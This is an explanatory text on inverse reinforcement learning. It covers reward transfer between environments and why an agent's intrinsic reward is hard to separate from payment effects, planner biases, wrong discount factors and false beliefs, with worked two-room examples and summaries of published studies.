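Even after the observer has a rule for choosing one reward, the prediction depends on how well the data determine that reward. *Reward Transfer from Inverse Reinforcement Learning* (Hao, van der Laan and colleagues, 2026) studies an observer who has expert demonstrations from one environment, such as a test track, and wants a policy for another, such as city streets. The dynamics, discount factor and temperature may all differ between the two. The observer's only data from the new environment are a record of which states followed which actions, and those actions need not have been good.

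The bound on the squared error in the new environment's Q-values has one term for each set of data, and each term shrinks with the square root of the number of observations. The loss from following the resulting policy is at most proportional to the square root of the whole bound. Halving the bound on this loss therefore takes about sixteen times as much data from both environments. The guarantee also requires the data to cover the situations that the best policy would lead to, and it weakens as the new temperature falls.

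Hao and colleagues solve the equations for both environments together. The obvious alternative is to estimate the reward first and then treat it as known when computing the new policy, but this carries any error left over from fitting the first environment into the second. Solving jointly removes the main effect of that error, though errors in the estimated dynamics remain.

The comparison of the two procedures used a simulator of sepsis treatment with 128 patient states and 8 combinations of treatments. In the new environment, patients responded differently. With 2,500 episodes of expert treatment and 25,000 episodes from the new environment, solving the equations together reduced the average squared error in the state values, which estimate how well patients will do, from 83 to 7. The resulting treatment policy improved only slightly, with the loss from following it falling from 0.171 to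 0.168.

All these guarantees apply to a reward that the observer has first chosen by convention. Hao and colleagues fix the average reward in each state under a chosen policy, and in the simulator they used "no treatment" as the anchor. More data cannot correct a badly chosen anchor. In the two rooms, suppose an observer sets the reward for the action leading to A to zero and so recovers the rival reward. With more data, that observer would become more certain that the agent will head for B 29 per cent of the time after the doors are rewired.

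## When the intrinsic part changes or the agent is misunderstood

More data also cannot correct a wrong assumption about the agent. To split the total reward, the observer assumes that the intrinsic reward stays the same when the task reward changes, which psychologists have debated for decades. The observer also assumes that the agent is soft-optimal, with a known discount factor and correct beliefs about its environment, and few real people fit that description.

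### When payment weakens the motive

In a typical experiment, researchers reward some people for an interesting activity and give others nothing. They then stop the rewards and measure how much each group still chooses the activity when free to do as they like. *A meta-analytic review of experiments examining the effects of extrinsic rewards on intrinsic motivation* (Deci, Koestner and Ryan, 1999) combined 128 studies. Rewards for taking part lowered free-choice motivation by 0.40 standard deviations, rewards for finishing by 0.36 and rewards for doing well by 0.28. Rewards for taking part or finishing also lowered people's reported interest, but by less than half as much.

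An earlier meta-analysis by Cameron and Pierce found that rewards do minimal harm to intrinsic motivation, and that this harm is largely irrelevant to education policy. Deci, Koestner and Ryan (2001), in *Extrinsic Rewards and Intrinsic Motivation in Education*, call that analysis seriously flawed. Critics maintain that rewards are not generally harmful and can raise motivation for dull tasks.

*When do extrinsic rewards undermine intrinsic motivation?* (Lehtivuori, 2023) analysed 142 randomised laboratory experiments and a separate set of workplace studies. In the laboratory, tangible rewards lowered free-choice behaviour by 0.39 standard deviations, while positive feedback raised it by 0.33. Rewards had no clear overall effect on the interest people reported. In the workplace studies, performance pay had no significant link with intrinsic motivation, although the results varied enormously.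 The link was weakly negative where employees saw the pay as controlling. These workplace studies were observational, so they cannot show what the pay caused.

The laboratory results are a problem for anyone who uses payments to measure an intrinsic reward. Lehtivuori found no significant harm from unexpected rewards or from rewards that did not depend on doing the task, but neither kind is useful for measurement. An unexpected reward cannot affect the choice that came before it, and a reward given regardless of what the agent does adds the same amount to every action, so it does not change which action the agent prefers.

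Because the experiments measure behaviour after the rewards stop, they also show that the order of conditions matters. Suppose a period of payment lowers the value of being in room B from 1 to 0.6, and the effect lasts. An agent that chose B 71 per cent of the time before the payment would choose it 63 per cent of the time afterwards. Running the conditions forwards and then backwards would cancel a steady drift but not this kind of drop. Comparing the first unpaid condition with its repeat would reveal the drop.

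### A wrong estimate that fits perfectly

It is harder to see whether the motive is weaker while the payment lasts, because the payment affects behaviour too. Suppose the agent in the two rooms values B at 1 because it enjoys a puzzle there. Room A is bare. The discount factor is 0.9 and the temperature is 1. Somebody now pays the agent m for each step in B, and this takes half of m off its enjoyment. The total reward in B is then

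(1 − 0.5m) + m = 1 + 0.5m

An observer who assumes the enjoyment is constant sees the agent respond to payment half as strongly as expected and concludes that the agent's temperature is 2. Since it heads for B 71 per cent of the time without payment, the observer also concludes that the puzzle is worth 2.

| Agent | No payment | Paid 0.5 for being in B | Paid 1 for being in B | Paid 1 for being in A |
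|---|---|---|---|---|
| True agent: enjoyment shrinks with payment | 71% | 75% | 79% | 50% |
| Observer's estimate: puzzle worth 2, temperature 2 | 71% | 75% | 79% | 61% |
| Constant enjoyment of 1, temperature 1 | 71% | 79% | 86% | 50% |

The table gives the probability that the agent heads for B. The estimate fits the first three columns exactly, even though it doubles the value of the puzzle. New dynamics would not reveal the error, because a soft-optimal policy depends only on the total reward divided by the temperature, and this ratio is the same for the true agent and the estimate under each of these payments. The error shows up only when somebody pays the agent to be in A, where the agent has no enjoyment for the payment to weaken.

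The effect of payment might also be sudden. If any payment, whatever its size, took 0.4 off the enjoyment, an observer who compared no payment with a payment of 0.5 would estimate a value of 5 and a temperature of 5. This estimate would fit both payment levels, so the observer would need a third to detect the error. With a payment of 1, the observer would expect the agent to head for B 75 per cent of the time, but the agent would do so 81 per cent of the time.

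### Preferences or irrationality?

Even if the intrinsic reward is constant, the observer needs to know how the agent turns rewards into behaviour. Armstrong and Mindermann (2017), in *Occam's razor is insufficient to infer the preferences of irrational agents*, call this process the planner, which includes all of the agent's skill and biases. The observer sees only the resulting policy, and for any policy and any reward, some planner would produce that policy from that reward. In the simplest case, the planner ignores the reward and always produces the same policy.

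Consider an agent that always heads for B. At least four combinations of planner and reward explain this.

| Planner | Reward |
|---|---|
| Plans ahead and picks the best action | Being in B is worth 1 |
| Plans ahead and picks the worst action | Being in B is worth −1 |
| Picks the action with the highest immediate reward | 1 for the action that normally leads to B |
| Heads for B whatever the reward | None |

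If the agent still headed for B after the doors were rewired, that would rule out the third explanation. The other three predict the same behaviour under any dynamics. Offering the agent known payments rules out two of these, because an agent that picked the worst action would avoid the payments and one that ignored rewards would not respond to them.

However, if a planner's bias is the same in every task, we cannot distinguish it from an intrinsic reward by observing behaviour. Suppose an agent gets no intrinsic reward from either room but always overestimates B by 0.3 when it chooses. In every task and under all dynamics, it behaves exactly like an agent that judges B correctly and gets an intrinsic reward of 0.3 there. More generally, we can replace any intrinsic reward θ with any other θ′ and predict the same behaviour by assuming that the planner misjudges every total by θ − θ′.

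When several explanations fit equally well, scientists often choose the simplest. Armstrong and Mindermann measure simplicity by the length of the shortest computer program that produces the planner and the reward. Applying the planner to the reward gives the policy, so no explanation can be much shorter than the shortest description of the policy. The degenerate explanations come close to this minimum, since "always do this" adds almost nothing to that description. Reversing both the planner and the reward adds only a few symbols to the program, so we cannot even use simplicity to determine whether the agent likes B or hates it.

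A sensible explanation would probably be longer, because it has to specify how strong each bias is in each situation. For example, it has to explain why irrelevant numbers affect what people will pay for chocolate more than what they will pay for wine. Armstrong and Mindermann give qualitative arguments that the sensible explanation is longer, and call this claim a conjecture. The argument also depends on using a reasonable programming language, because someone could design one in which the sensible explanation was a single character.

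They conclude that the observer needs "normative assumptions" about what people are likely to want or what counts as roughly rational. People often agree about each other's motives and mistakes, which suggests they share such assumptions. Soft-optimality is also a normative assumption, and the earlier theorems hold only if it is true.

### How wrong can the model be?

Skalse and Abate study which errors in the model of the agent are harmless. By their stricter standard, the inferred reward must rank all policies in the same order as the true reward. The soft-optimal model still meets this standard if its temperature is wrong, but not if anything else about it is wrong. The same holds for the Boltzmann-rational model, in which the agent computes values as if it would always act optimally. The weaker standard requires only that the inferred reward have the same optimal policies as the true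 one. By that standard, the Boltzmann-rational model also works for any agent that tries every action and takes the best ones most often. The model of a strictly optimal agent fails both standards if it is wrong in any way.

None of the three models tolerates an error in the dynamics or the discount factor, however small. On the 0-to-1 scale described earlier, such an error can put the inferred reward about 0.5 away from the true one, making the two nearly unrelated. These are worst cases that include extreme rewards, like the earlier results on transfer. Skalse and Abate also cite experiments by Chan and colleagues, in which wrong models of human behaviour caused large errors but better models reduced them.

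The tolerance for a wrong temperature does not extend to the split. If the observer's estimate of the total is c times too large, subtracting the task reward leaves

c(θ + R) − R = cθ + (c − 1)R

The second term is what remains of the task reward. If all the tasks involve coffee, this remainder appears in every task and looks like a lasting taste for coffee. A known payment can reveal the error, but only if the temperature stays the same.

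The temperature may change, because people may concentrate harder when money is at stake. Suppose an agent values B at 1, and its temperature falls from 1 to 0.5 when somebody pays it 0.5 for each step in A. Its log-odds of heading for B are then 0.9 × 0.5 / 0.5 = 0.9, the same as before the payment. An observer who assumed a fixed temperature would conclude that the agent did not care about money.

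Rawat and Rust describe the economists' account of randomness, in which the temperature reflects what the observer failed to record. These unrecorded factors may also matter more in some tasks than in others.

### An agent less patient than it seems

A wrong discount factor can also look like an intrinsic reward. Suppose the agent values B at 1, made up of 0.7 for coffee and 0.3 for company. Its discount factor is 0.5, but the observer assumes 0.9. With a temperature of 1, the agent's log-odds of heading for B are 0.5. The observer divides this by 0.9 and concludes that B is worth 0.56. Subtracting 0.7 for the coffee leaves −0.14 for the company, so the observer wrongly infers that the agent dislikes company.

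Locking the door does not reveal this mistake, because the agent then chooses each action half the time whatever its discount factor, but a door that jams half the time does. The observer then expects the agent to choose the action leading to B 61 per cent of the time, but the agent does so only 58 per cent, because it gives less weight than the observer assumes to being stuck in the wrong room later. More environments therefore help only if the discount factor affects behaviour differently in them.

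For people, there may be no correct discount factor. Skalse and Abate point to a large body of research suggesting that people discount hyperbolically, meaning they are especially impatient about short delays. The standard models all assume a single discount factor.

### Mistaken beliefs about the environment

An agent may also plan well but have false beliefs about how its environment works. Reddy, Dragan and Levine (2018), in *Where Do You Think You're Going?*, assume that people are soft-optimal under the dynamics they believe in, which may differ from the real ones. An observer who assumes that the agent plans with the real dynamics would mistake the effects of a false belief for preferences.

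Their method first learns the person's beliefs about the dynamics from tasks whose rewards the observer knows. It fits separate Q-values for each task but a single set of believed dynamics for all of them. The believed dynamics must connect each task's Q-values to its known reward, and the Q-values must make the person's actions likely. The method can then use these beliefs to infer the unknown reward of a new task.

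The first step requires several tasks because, with only one, the method can explain any behaviour by assuming that the person expects every action to lead straight to the goal. A second task with a different goal makes this explanation harder to sustain. Reddy and colleagues also tried assuming that the person expects each action to have an outcome that some available action could really produce. This made the estimates more accurate when the person's beliefs were fairly close to the truth.

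In a simulated grid, ordinary inverse reinforcement learning failed to find the reward of an agent with false beliefs, while the two-step method, which learns the beliefs before the reward, succeeded. Learning both at the same time worked better than chance but much worse than the two-step method. Reddy and colleagues link this to Armstrong and Mindermann's result.

In another experiment, 12 people played Lunar Lander, a game in which the player uses three engines to steer a spacecraft onto a landing site. Each of the nine possible sites was a separate task. Players crashed often, as though they underestimated gravity, and the method inferred that they expected the game to run more slowly than it did. A program then used these inferred beliefs to work out where each player was trying to go and chose the action that would actually take the spacecraft there. With this help, players landed successfully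 much more often and crashed less.

Nobody could compare the inferred beliefs with the players' real ones. Reddy and colleagues acknowledge that people might know the true dynamics but plan with a simpler version because it takes less effort. Slow reactions might also look like a belief that the game is slow. The program could help in any of these cases, so its success does not show which explanation is right.

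The method also assumes that the observer knows the total reward in the training tasks, whereas in the additive model the observer knows only the task part. If the players had an intrinsic reward, such as a dislike of using the main engine, an observer using the method could mistake it for a belief about what the engine does.

An observer cannot distinguish some beliefs from an intrinsic reward by watching behaviour. Suppose the agent doesn't care about company but wrongly believes that each step in room A has a one-in-ten chance of bringing a fine of 3. It expects to lose 0.3 per step there, so in every task and under any dynamics it behaves like an agent that gets 0.3 from company in B. If the agent keeps this belief, an observer can distinguish the two only with evidence from outside its ordinary behaviour, such as its reaction to learning that there is no fine.

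| Error | What the observer may wrongly conclude | Do new dynamics help? | Do new known payments help? |
|---|---|---|---|
| Enjoyment shrinks in proportion to payment | The agent enjoys the activity more than it does | No | Yes, if they reward something it does not enjoy |
| Wrong but constant temperature | Part of the task reward is intrinsic | No | Yes |
| Wrong discount factor | The intrinsic reward is larger or smaller than it is | Yes, if they change how long consequences last | Yes, if the temperature is known |
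| Wrong belief about what an action does | The agent likes or dislikes the action | Only if the agent understands the new dynamics | Yes, if they reward different outcomes |
| Imagined fine or fixed bias | The agent has a lasting preference | No | No |

### Testing a constant intrinsic reward

An observer with more conditions than the model needs can test these assumptions. Each new condition with known dynamics and a known task reward adds |S| × (|A| − 1) independent choice probabilities, but no new unknowns if the intrinsic reward and the temperature are constant. The crossed design described earlier provides these extra conditions for the two rooms.

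Suppose the observer estimates the reward and the temperature from three of its first four conditions, leaving out the one in which the door works and the agent gets 0.5 for choosing "stay". It then predicts behaviour in that condition and in the held-out condition, where the doors are rewired and the agent gets 0.5 for each step in A. The table gives the probability that an agent in room A chooses "switch".

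| What the observer has missed | Door works, paid to "stay": predicted | Actual | Held out: predicted | Actual |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Any payment halves the agent's liking for B | 65% | 52% | 39% | 50% |
| The discount factor is 0.5, not 0.9 | 53% | 52% | 49% | 44% |
| The agent values coins at half their face value | 68% | 68% | 34% | 34% |
| The agent doesn't care about B but expects to lose 1 per step in A through imagined fines | 65% | 65% | 39% | 39% |

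The first agent clearly fails the test. If the prediction were exact, about 160 choices in the held-out condition would give the observer an 80 per cent chance of detecting the difference. Detecting the wrong discount factor would take about 800 choices. The prediction is an estimate, so the real numbers would be higher.

The third and fourth agents pass, however many choices the observer records. Undervaluing coins has the same effect as enjoyment that falls by half of every payment, provided that it falls this way for everything the observer pays for. The imagined fine passes because its effect never changes. A hidden wish to please the experimenter would pass for the same reason.

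Passing the test is also weak evidence about conditions unlike those tested. A liking for company that persists under a payment of 0.5 may not persist under a payment of 50.

When a prediction fails, the observer knows that some assumption is wrong but not which one. The agent may have changed how much it likes B, concentrated harder because money was offered, or misunderstood the rewired doors. Predictions about a curious agent can also fail because its knowledge has changed, even if it values information as much as before. The observer can narrow down the cause by changing one thing at a time, for example by giving the agent more practice with the new doors before recording its choices.

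### What to do when the test fails

One option is to include the effect of payment in the model. If payment can change the intrinsic reward in any way, every task again has its own unknown reward, and observation cannot separate the two parts. The effect can be estimated if it is described by a single number k, the amount enjoyment falls per unit of payment. In the puzzle example, a payment of 1 for being in A leaves the agent indifferent, so the puzzle is worth 1 and the temperature must also be 1. A payment of 1 for being in B then raises the total there by only 0.5, so k is 0.5. This works only because the observer can pay the agent for being in room A without weakening a motive.

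The observer could instead assume a constant intrinsic reward only across similar tasks. When the payment for being in B is between 0 and 2, the wrong estimate of 2 for the puzzle and 2 for the temperature predicts the agent's behaviour perfectly. A manager doesn't need the correct split to predict how this agent will respond to a slightly larger bonus for the same work, but does need it to move the agent to different work.

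If neither option is available, the observer can report every intrinsic reward that fits the observed behaviour. Suppose the observer has only given the agent extrinsic rewards for being in B and believes that k is between 0 and 0.5. The puzzle's intrinsic reward could then be anything from 1 to 2. With an extrinsic reward of 1 for being in A, the agent would head for B between 50 and 61 per cent of the time.

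Lazzati and Metelli choose a policy by averaging over the rewards that fit the behaviour, but they assume that the observer knows how the agent turns rewards into behaviour (its planner). If the observer does not know this, the set of candidates has to pair rewards with different possible planners. It cannot include every planner, because each reward with a sensible planner would then be accompanied by the opposite reward with the reversed planner, and weighting the two equally would make the average reward zero everywhere. The observer therefore has to decide which kinds of irrationality to consider before using the set to make any decision.
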